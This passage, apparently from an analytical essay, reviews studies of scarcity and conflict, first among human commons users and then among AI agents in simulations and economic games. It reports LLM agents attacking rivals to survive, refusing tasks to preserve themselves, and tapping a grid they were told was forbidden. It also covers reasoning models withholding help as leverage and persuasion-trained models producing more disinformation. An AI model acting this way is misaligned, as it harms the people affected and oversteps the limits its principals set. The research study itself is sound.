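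Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2014) gave somewhat lower figures for temperature in a later review, *Climate and Conflict*: 2.4% for violence between individuals and 11.3% for conflict between groups. They also acknowledged that the effect varies between settings and that researchers still had to identify what links climate to conflict. This uncertainty makes it hard to project the effect of global warming. So does adaptation, because people can plant different crops or dig wells if the heat lasts for decades, but not if it lasts for one summer.

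Studies linking heat to conflict are limited in what they can show about scarcity, because heat may lead to violence in more than one way. A hot year may ruin the harvest, and a farmer with nothing to sell may join a militia that feeds him. But heat also makes people irritable. Richard Larrick and his colleagues found in 2011 that baseball pitchers whose teammates had been hit by a ball were more likely to hit an opposing batter on hot days, which a shortage of food cannot explain. Scarcity is a more plausible link for rebellions in farming regions than for fights between individuals, but the pooled figures do not separate its effects from those of irritability.

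### Sharing a pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a limited resource will ruin it if each is free to take as much as he likes. In his example, a herder who adds a cow to a pasture open to all keeps the whole gain, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner 1 unit of benefit but does 2 units of damage to the grass. The herders share the damage equally, so each loses 0.2 units.

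- One herder who adds a cow gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.

This is a social dilemma, like the fish farms on the lake. It can arise even if the herders aren't greedy, since each may want the milk for his children. Hardin thought the remedy was either to divide the pasture into private property or to have an authority restrict its use, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He later wrote that he should have described the tragedy as one of *unmanaged* commons.

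The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users managed the commons themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she drew on the anthropologist Robert Netting's research in Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. Its families owned their gardens, grain fields and hay meadows privately but shared the high summer pastures and most of the forest. In 1483 the villagers signed an agreement setting up an association to regulate the use of the shared land.

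A rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. The winter hay came mostly from the household's own meadows, so a family could not take more of the pasture from its neighbours just by buying another cow. The rule was also easy to check, because the cows went up the mountain together and an official counted them, since each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. The official could fine anyone who exceeded the limit and keep half the fine.

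In the example with ten herders, a fine above 0.8 makes an extra cow a loss if the official always notices it. If he notices only half the extra cows, the fine must be above 1.6. Paying him from the fines gave him a reason to look, and counting the cows in public made it hard for him to invent an offence.

The cattle owners voted on the rules themselves and had to help maintain paths and spread manure. A forester marked the trees that the village could cut for firewood and timber. Teams from the households felled them, stacked the wood in equal piles and drew lots for them. Since the teams didn't know which pile they would get, they gained nothing by making one larger than the rest.

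These rules were designed for villagers who would cheat if they could, and Törbel did not have enough grass for every cow its people might have liked to keep. The pastures still lasted for centuries, which is evidence against the view that either scarcity or self-interest is enough to produce ruinous competition. But peace among the villagers depended partly on keeping other people out. A stranger who bought land in the village gained no right to the shared pasture.

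Ostrom chose Törbel because its institutions had lasted, so it can't show how often people manage a commons successfully. A change of rules in one place is better evidence of what the rules do. In the early 1970s, fishermen at Alanya in Turkey were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. After years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of fishing spots. Each September they drew lots for starting places, and then every boat moved one spot along each day, so that all of them got a turn at the best ones. A fisherman who arrived at a good spot on his day had a strong reason to chase off an intruder, so the system needed little other enforcement. The fighting largely stopped, although good spots were still scarce.

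Other fishermen on the Turkish coast failed to agree on such rules. At Bodrum, trawlers, small boats and newcomers supplying the tourist trade all fished the same waters, no organisation represented them all, and they overfished and quarrelled. They wanted much the same things as the men at Alanya, but there were more of them, they fished in different ways, and they could not easily keep others out. In 2010 Michael Cox and his colleagues reviewed 91 studies of shared resources and found broad support for the conditions that Ostrom thought helped such arrangements last, including clear limits on who may use the resource, monitoring, and penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences.

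## Artificial agents in simulated worlds with scarce resources

The table of results from Namibia had an empty row because researchers cannot recruit herders without human motives, but they can build artificial agents that lack those motives. In a simulated world, the experimenter chooses what each agent is rewarded for and how fast the food grows back, and can rerun the same world with only one of these changed, which nobody could do with the fishermen of Alanya and Bodrum.

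### Apples and a tagging beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward, so the only benefit is having the apples to oneself while it is gone.

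The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They had no evolved temperament and were not trained on human writing. The researchers varied how long the apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or when tagging a rival removed it for longer.

Simple arithmetic shows why both settings matter. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, and tagging its rival takes six steps, during which the agent picks nothing.

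- If one apple grows every ten steps, two agents sharing equally get 0.05 apples per step each. Removing the rival for 50 steps gains 2.5 apples and loses at most 0.3, so tagging is worthwhile.
- If the removal lasts only four steps, it gains 0.2 apples, which may not repay the 0.3.
- If one apple grows at every step, both agents already pick as fast as they can. Tagging gains nothing and loses three apples.

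More capable agents were more aggressive in this game. Agents with larger networks fired at rivals more often, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more often, since the extra apples come only after the rival is gone.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the distance was greater. Larger networks cooperated more in this game, because finding a partner is harder to learn than hunting alone. Greater ability therefore helped agents learn whichever profitable strategy was more difficult, whether that was conflict or cooperation.

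Gathering shows that aggression can arise without human motives. But each agent earned a reward only for apples it collected itself, so the experiment varied scarcity and kept self-interest fixed. A defender of premise 1 could fairly object that the researchers had built in the selfishness.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write a single program to control all ten agents in a version of Gathering. Each program was scored on the agents' average reward. Between attempts, the models were shown only this score in some runs, and in others they were also shown measures of equality, sustainability and peace. When shown the extra measures, the models wrote programs that divided the map into territories and did not attack. When shown only the score, they wrote combat routines that wasted moves, although Gemini's programs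 collected almost the same number of apples either way (4.58 and 4.59 per step for the whole group).

So apples that take time to grow back need not lead to fighting when the agents are scored as a group. But Gallego did not vary the supply of apples, and the ten agents all ran the same program, so they shared a plan, which rivals usually don't.

### Sharing a fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, put language models in charge of a commons like those Ostrom studied. In their simulation, GovSim, the agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. Each run has five agents, all using the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses the simulation, gives the fishery's rules. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how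 much to catch, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100. If the stock falls below 5, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months, and each agent is told to maximise its own long-run harvest.

If all five agents take 10 units a month, the 50 that remain grow back to 100, and each agent ends the year with 120. If they each take 20 in the first month, they get nothing afterwards. If one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, the remaining 40 units double to only 80. To restore the full stock, the group can then take only 30 the next month, or 6 each. The greedy agent has gained 10 units and lost 4, while each of the others has lost 4.

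Piatti and colleagues found that all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. An agent that cannot work out how its catch will affect next month's stock may overfish without meaning to, so these failures don't necessarily show that the models were greedy. When the researchers told agents how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, groups did better, even though a purely selfish agent could have used the same information to cheat more precisely.

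GovSim kept the supply fixed, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) varies it and lets the agents govern themselves. They can fine members for large catches, move fish from one agent to another or expel a member. The lake supplies more than enough fish for all five agents, exactly enough, or too little to feed them all. When there was more than enough, self-government raised the rate at which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the harvest could not feed everyone.

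Rules can stop people from wasting a sufficient supply, as they did at Törbel, but if there is food for only four, the rules can decide only who goes without. Earlier savings made the agents much less inclined to expel anyone, so a temporary shortage may do less harm where people have savings.

### Language models with little left to live on

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight language models in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple programs gather food on a grid. Moving uses energy, and agents die when they run out. They can share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt gave these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

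In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. Before one attack, an agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami did not run the same two-agent test with plenty of food, so these figures cannot show how much of the aggression came from scarcity. In a separate, longer simulation, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, but that world also had far more agents, and they could reproduce.

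Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure, sometimes from across a zone of lethal poison. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross the poison. They see this as self-preservation overriding the task. GPT-4o may also have avoided the poison in order to complete the task, since the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon kill the agent, possibly before it reached the treasure. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed in every trial, even when they had to cross the poison.

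Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, compared levels of supply. They put four copies of a model in a world where each needed about 12.5 units of power to last 13 turns. Agents could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, which gave them 10 units at a time. In the prompt, the researchers warned agents that the grid served hospitals and homes and that using it harmed people. They tested 11 models, running each one ten times at every supply level.

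| Supply | Power each agent starts with | Shared battery | What the agents need to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 30 | Nothing more |
| Medium | 15 | 15 | Nothing more |
| Low | 10 | 10 | 2.5 units each from the battery |

Even at the low level, all four could survive without using the grid if they shared the battery equally. Five of the 11 models changed their use of the grid significantly with the supply. Qwen 2.5 72B used it 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it at any level. Gemini Flash 1.5 8B was one of the five, but it also used the grid so rarely that the change cannot have been large.

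Scarcity increased harmful behaviour among the Qwen agents but did not start it. They tapped the grid about 20 times per run even when they already had more than twice the power they needed. This may be partly because the instructions gave each agent the "primary goal" of surviving by maintaining its personal power. An agent told to protect its supply may keep adding to it, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps recounting its paperclips.

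### More pressure, fewer attacks

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, reports that attacks between agents fell as food became harder to get, the opposite of what we would expect if scarcity simply made agents more aggressive. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a grid with a constant supply of food and tokens, a second currency. They could gather, trade, fight or train. Pasichnyk varied only how much food each agent had to consume per turn. Completed trades peaked when this requirement was at a middling level. The paper's title refers to an idea from psychology that performance is best under moderate stress.

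The fall in attacks comes mostly from counting them without allowing for deaths. Under high pressure, agents died quickly, so fewer were left to attack anyone. Dividing by the number of actions gives a different picture:

| Food needed per turn | Total actions | Attacks | Attacks per 100 actions | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 648 | 76 | 11.7 | 11 | 1.7 |
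| 4 | 537 | 63 | 11.7 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 419 | 61 | 14.6 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 308 | 39 | 12.7 | 16 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 201 | 19 | 9.5 | 8 | 4.0 |

An agent's tendency to attack changed little across the range of pressure. Trade still peaked in the middle of the range, but agents under the greatest pressure completed more than twice as many trades per action as those under the least.

Each row is a single run. Pasichnyk repeated only the easiest level, with similar results (85 attacks and 12 trades). But an earlier run at that level, on a previous version of the program, produced 37 trades, more than the middling level did. Trade may therefore not peak at the middling level.

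In another run, Pasichnyk made food easy to get but let agents compete for mates, and no agent attacked another. This suggests that whether agents attack depends on what they can gain as well as how easily they can eat. But that run also used a smaller grid and new actions, including one for sending messages.

### Own energy or everyone's

In all these language-model studies, the researchers either told the agents to look after themselves or left their goal unstated. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) varied the goal and the supply of resources separately. Five small language models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, shared a world for up to 30 rounds. Writing used up energy, and larger models used more per token. Agents earned energy by doing jobs, which were test questions, and agents that solved the same job split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy stopped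 working until another donated some.

The researchers prompted agents to maximise either their own energy or the total energy of all agents. Each round had either 12 jobs or 6. The researchers ran every combination five times.

| Goal | Jobs per round | Times agents chose the same job, per run | Donations by the most generous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own energy | 12 | 12.8 | None |
| Own energy | 6 | 17.2 | None |
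| Everyone's energy | 12 | 8.6 | 29% of its actions |
| Everyone's energy | 6 | 10.0 | 24% of its actions |

Donations depended heavily on the agents' goal and little on scarcity. Halving the number of jobs added 4.4 clashes over jobs per run when agents pursued their own energy, but only 1.4 when they pursued everyone's. Scarcity may therefore increase clashes more among agents with separate goals, but with five runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. Agents also didn't apply for jobs while donating or after shutting down, which by itself reduces clashes.

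The shortage was also mild, since six jobs were still enough for five agents, although only two of the jobs gave the highest reward. Choosing the same job as another agent is competition, but not necessarily conflict. In another version with 12 jobs, agents could use a little energy to ruin a job for everyone. Only one model did so, four times in all, and only when its goal was its own energy. But agents with that goal more often advised several others to take the same job while avoiding it themselves, which would leave them with less competition.

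The common goal did not make the group better off. The smaller models gave energy to the larger ones, which used energy faster than they earned it. The most generous model ran out of energy in two of five runs with 12 jobs, but never when it worked only for itself. The agents competed less when they cared about everyone, but they still had to judge where their help would do the most good.

### Why the results conflict

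More recent studies also report conflicting effects of scarcity. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, aggression was higher with abundant food than in most other conditions, and moderate scarcity encouraged coordination. By contrast, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) finds that trading agents low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending misleading or otherwise improper messages. If 10% of an agent's messages were improper in ordinary conditions, that would mean about 15% when stock was low. When other language models judged the messages, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically clear. The researchers also did not assign stock levels at random, so agents that ran low may have differed in other ways.

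Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. When Mohammadi and Yavari compared pairs of models at the same level of supply, 84% of the pairs behaved significantly differently. Pasichnyk's results come from a single model that is old by 2026 standards, so they would be a poor guide to AI agents in general even with a hundred runs.

The wording of a prompt can affect agents' behaviour more than the supply of resources does. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. In Mohammadi and Yavari's world, scarcity raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the forbidden power grid from 47% of turns to 69%. A system that added messages about guilt after each use, and about satisfaction after helpful acts, reduced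 this to 15%, although power was just as scarce.

Mohammadi and Yavari found almost no transfers of power between agents and concluded that current models have little capacity to cooperate. Their original prompt may also have contributed to this result by discouraging cooperation. In it, they warned agents not to "get stuck in endless negotiation" because every turn spent talking used up power.

Masumori and Ikegami's rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the game sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Since the test included eight models, one such result by chance would not be very surprising.

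These worlds also resemble stories that the models were trained on. Two starving strangers with no food in sight are a familiar scene in fiction, and "You are Agent 7 in a survival arena", the kind of opening Pasichnyk used, suggests how the story should continue. Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o's attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct, and their evidence is that the attacks became rarer when the prompt mentioned a game. But the same change would be expected under Boudry's interpretation that the models are role-playing.

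*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which the prompt's description did not match the real incentives. The prompt told the agents that they were drawing on a common stock, but the program always granted their requests in full and refilled the stock whenever it was empty. No agent could affect another, so there was nothing to compete for. The agents still acted according to the description. They may have been following a familiar script, or they may have believed what they were told. Either way, if a study of scarcity changes both the supply and its description, its results cannot show which of them changed the behaviour.

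### Crossing the agent's goal with scarcity

A better experiment would combine three goals with two levels of supply. Each agent would try to get as much as possible for itself, for a named principal such as a hospital, or for everyone in the simulated world. Food would be plentiful in half the runs and scarce in the other half. Premise 1 and the argument about loyal agents make different predictions for the scarce runs:

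| Agent's goal | If competition needs selfish motives | If partial goals and scarcity are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Its own gain | Attacks | Attacks |
| Its principal's gain | Few attacks | Attacks |
| Everyone's gain | Few attacks | Few attacks |

Testing the middle row, where an agent works for a particular principal, would distinguish between them. This row is also the closest to the AI systems that companies sell, but none of the studies above tested it. Hansen and colleagues compared the first and third goals. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) comes close in another way, since it gives agents different moral characters and includes a version with fewer resources, but having a moral character is not the same as working for a particular principal.

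For agents like Leibo's, we can largely predict the result in the middle row from theory. The learning algorithm receives only a number, so it makes no difference whether a reward of 1 stands for an apple the agent keeps or one it delivers to a hospital. The first two rows would therefore show the same results, apart from chance differences. If every agent instead earned a reward for all the apples anyone collected, tagging would help only if the agents got in one another's way.

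The question remains open for language models, because the words describing who benefits may affect their behavior. A model might attack less when a hospital benefits than when the model itself does, because it has learned from human writing that hospitals are good and greed is bad. Or it might attack more for the hospital, as a father may take risks for his children that he would not take for himself.

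The runs with plentiful food would test whether scarcity causes the attacks. If agents attacked just as often when they gained nothing by it, scarcity could not be the reason, and a copied motive or the story would be a better explanation. To tell those two apart, the researchers could run a version without the dramatic cues, describing the same payoffs as a dull job of filling storage bins. They would also need to confirm that anything one agent took left less for the others.

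Such an experiment would need many more runs than most of these studies used. Researchers would need about 93 runs in each of the six conditions, or 558 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 50% to 30% at the usual standard of statistical significance. That covers one model and one description. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations for less than $30, so the experiment should be affordable even with several descriptions and more expensive models.

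## Language models in economic games and in competition for customers

Economic games give a model much less of a story to continue than the simulated worlds of the last section, which often involved starving strangers. The prompt lists how many points each player has and how each choice would change them, and the model then chooses. Economists have run the same games with people for decades, so researchers can compare the models' choices with people's, though the models' training data probably includes descriptions of those experiments.

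### Free-riding by reasoning models

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept what he is given. A player who cares only about his own money keeps all of it, and one who gives some away can't be doing so out of fear of retaliation. In the public goods game, which the Namibian herders played, contributing helps the group at the contributor's expense.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game for four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps or contributes all of them. The experimenters double the contributions and share them equally, so a contribution of 100 returns 50 points to every player. The contributor loses 50 points and the other three gain 50 each. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times with four pairs of models, each made up of an ordinary language model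 and a reasoning model from the same company.

| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Contributions in 100 public goods games | Average gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 96 and 20 | 50% and 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version (Google) | 100 and 2 | 47% and 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23 and 0 | 49% and 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 99 and 93 | 41% and 32% |

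The reasoning model was less generous in every pair, but the difference varied greatly. DeepSeek-V3 seldom contributed even without reasoning, and Claude nearly always contributed even with it. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it uses a single model with reasoning switched on or off, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other parts of their training.

In another experiment, Li and Shirado also kept the model the same, but made GPT-4o write out its reasoning before choosing. The share of games in which it contributed fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write 15 steps, with most of the fall occurring by five or six. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%. In one run, the last step GPT-4o set itself was to "ensure self-interest", although it had not been prompted to look after itself.

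They then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. GPT-4o began by contributing about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. At those rates, the average earnings per round would be:

| Group | Each GPT-4o earns | Each o1 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-4o | 195 | |
| Two of each | 120 | 195 |
| Four o1 | | 120 |

In the mixed group, o1 earns as much as GPT-4o does in a group of only GPT-4o models, but at its partners' expense. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, however, and although o1 contributed somewhat more, cooperation in these groups ended below 50%. If both models contributed 45% of the time, each would earn 145, which is less than a member of an all-GPT-4o group earns. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 models gained 740. A group whose members always contributed would have gained 4,000.

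Muir found the same pattern among his hens, where the birds that did best in a cage could make the whole cage do worse. A company would choose o1 if it compared agents within mixed groups, but GPT-4o if it compared whole groups.

### Paying to enforce cooperation

People often sustain contributions by punishing those who don't contribute, as they did in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same opportunity. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. Before contributing, each copy chose whether to join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or fine each other, or one without that option.

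Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens and nearly always joined the group with rewards and fines. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens and gave five or fewer in 69% of its decisions. It explained one such decision by writing that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Models whose cooperation declined were more likely to mention Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

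The results for another reasoning model, o3-mini, don't fit the paper's title as well. OpenAI lets users set how much o3-mini reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But at the high setting it earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Contributions of that size should have earned each copy about 47 tokens, so fines presumably destroyed the difference (each fine takes one token from the punisher and three from the target). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting only once, so this may have been an unlucky run. Still, it illustrates how agents can also do badly when enforcing cooperation destroys more than cooperation gains.

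### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Companies have since replaced all these models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. It tested two of the smaller models both with and without reasoning, and switching reasoning on made almost no difference to how often they cooperated in these repeated games. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

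Cooperation correlated more strongly with which company made a model than with the model's reasoning ability. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 71.5%, and GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest, 1.5%. But the two models did not face the same opponents. The nine most advanced models played only against simple programs, such as tit-for-tat or one that always defects, and played each game only once against each program. The smaller models also played one another. A model that copies its partner will cooperate more with cooperative partners, so some of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small and large models may be due to their different opponents. GPT-5 Nano's low rate can't be explained this way, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had just cooperated.

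How much most of the newer models cooperate depends strongly on how their partner behaves. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) averaged 91% cooperation with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

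Such reciprocity can also be self-interested, since someone who wants the most points for himself should cooperate while a partner can still retaliate. The last round, when retaliation is no longer possible, is therefore more informative than the average. Affonso told the models they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through the ninth, then cooperated in none of the tenth rounds. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game. They may also keep copying a cooperative partner out of habit.

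*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested language models in a setting with no market, where they lost nothing by sharing and so lacked the usual excuse for withholding help. Even so, 39.3% of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3 contained plans to withhold help or use it as leverage. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was zero. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Not all the failures came from plans to withhold help, since GPT-4.1-mini rarely had such thoughts but did badly because it was not competent enough.

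Some of the difference may come from earlier in training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small models at three stages of training. At the first stage, the models had learned only to continue text. Developers then trained them on example answers, and finally on people's preferences or numerical rewards. In a repeated game where players could pay to give each other a larger benefit, the models paid about 54% of the time at the first stage, 14% at the second and 10% at the third.

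The first-stage versions may have been choosing almost at random rather than being generous, so this pattern may not mean that developers trained the models to be selfish. In the public goods game, these versions contributed 60% of the time when they got back 0.8 of each unit and 57% when they got back only 0.4, which is not far from a coin toss. After training on examples, the models contributed 43% of the time at the higher return and 34% at the lower one, so they were responding more to the payoffs. The prompts also included an instruction to seek a high payoff over the long run, and a model that follows instructions well will try harder to do that.

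The trained models would all have earned more by contributing, though. Showing them the last forty rounds instead of the last two also lowered cooperation, by 8 points after training on examples and by 11 after the final stage, but by only about 1 point at the first stage. A longer record contains more old defections to react to, which may make retaliation harder to end.

### What do the games measure?

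A model that keeps its points might do so because it wants them. It might also assume that players are supposed to collect points, as people do in Monopoly without being greedy, or it might be repeating a textbook answer. These explanations predict different behaviour when researchers change the instructions or the payoffs.

The assumption about players has some support from choices that affect nobody else. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models choices such as a certain $5 or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. Reasoning models usually chose the option with the higher average value, even when the prompt gave them no goal. This can't be selfish, since nobody loses by it. But a model that brings the same habit to a public goods game will keep its points, even if it has no dislike of the other players, because keeping them always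 leaves it with 50 more than contributing does.

The dictator game suggests that we should be equally cautious about generosity. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, found that most of the eight models they tested tended to split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Some models often gave away more than half. But models don't need money, and the dollars were imaginary, so giving them away was not much of a sacrifice. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also far more generous when the same currency was called "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", a difference that is hard to explain by any motive.

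*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) varied the instructions more systematically, using twelve models that anyone can download. Telling a model that it was self-interested eliminated cooperation in two models that otherwise cooperated every time. Asking one of these, Qwen3-8B, to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Even listing the two actions in the opposite order, which is irrelevant to the game, lowered cooperation by 58 points in another model, Qwen3-14B. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) likewise finds that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changes how often models cooperate, although the choice is otherwise identical.

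Bin Tareaf's results also differ from game to game in a way that a stable motive would not predict:

| Model | Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | Share contributed in the first round of a public goods game | Share contributed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |

Qwen3-4B is more selfish than Qwen3-32B in the prisoner's dilemma but less selfish in the public goods game. By contrast, Peysakhovich and his colleagues found that people who were generous in one game tended to be generous in others.

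Bin Tareaf altered the payoffs of the ultimatum game to test for recall. In the usual version, a player who refuses an offer gets nothing, and people tend to refuse offers below about a third of the money. In the altered version, a player who refused got 40 points out of 100, so a player who wanted points should have refused anything below 40. Only R1-Distill, a reasoning model, did this consistently. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human results better than it fits the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points.

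Qwen3-8B seems not to have responded to the new rule at all. It accepted every offer in the usual version too, and when it divided the money itself, it offered only about 22 points. Its acceptance of 10 points, which left the other player with 90, is therefore weak evidence of generosity. R1-Distill did respond to the rule, which suggests that reasoning can make a model take account of the payoffs. If so, models may cooperate less when they reason partly because a calculation replaces a familiar, friendly answer. However, these were mostly small models, and R1-Distill completed only part of the tests.

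The games are therefore weak evidence of whether a model wants anything. They are better evidence of what it will do under a particular prompt, but only if the researchers have tried several wordings. That is still useful, because a purchasing agent that treats every negotiation as a contest for points does the same harm whatever its reason.

### Training models to win over an audience

Researchers tested finished models in most of these experiments. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to beat a competitor and looked for side effects. The paper's title refers to Alexander's essay about competition destroying what people value. Pilgrim and colleagues cited El and Zou's experiment in their study of selection.

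El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each said what they thought of the two messages and chose the one they preferred.

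El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce similar text. In the other method, text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each audience member would say about the messages, so that it would learn which parts of a message had worked.

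They then used GPT-4o to check new messages for five kinds of harmful content. These are the rates before training and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets:

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% to 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26%) |
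| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% to 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% to 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% to 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (+40%) |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the prompts had told the models to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, a 40% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation meant about four more misleading pitches per thousand. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media disinformation, but Qwen's rate was still lower than Llama's, even after Llama's had fallen.

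The examples also vary in seriousness. One sales pitch could mislead a buyer because it described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the source was at least 78. Populist rhetoric, such as accusing opponents of an "assault on our Constitution", may be unpleasant without being false.

People checked twenty messages for each kind of harmful content and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. But ten harmless messages are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1 or 2%, which is as large as several of the rates in the table. False alarms alone wouldn't explain an increase, unless training also made the messages more likely to trigger them.

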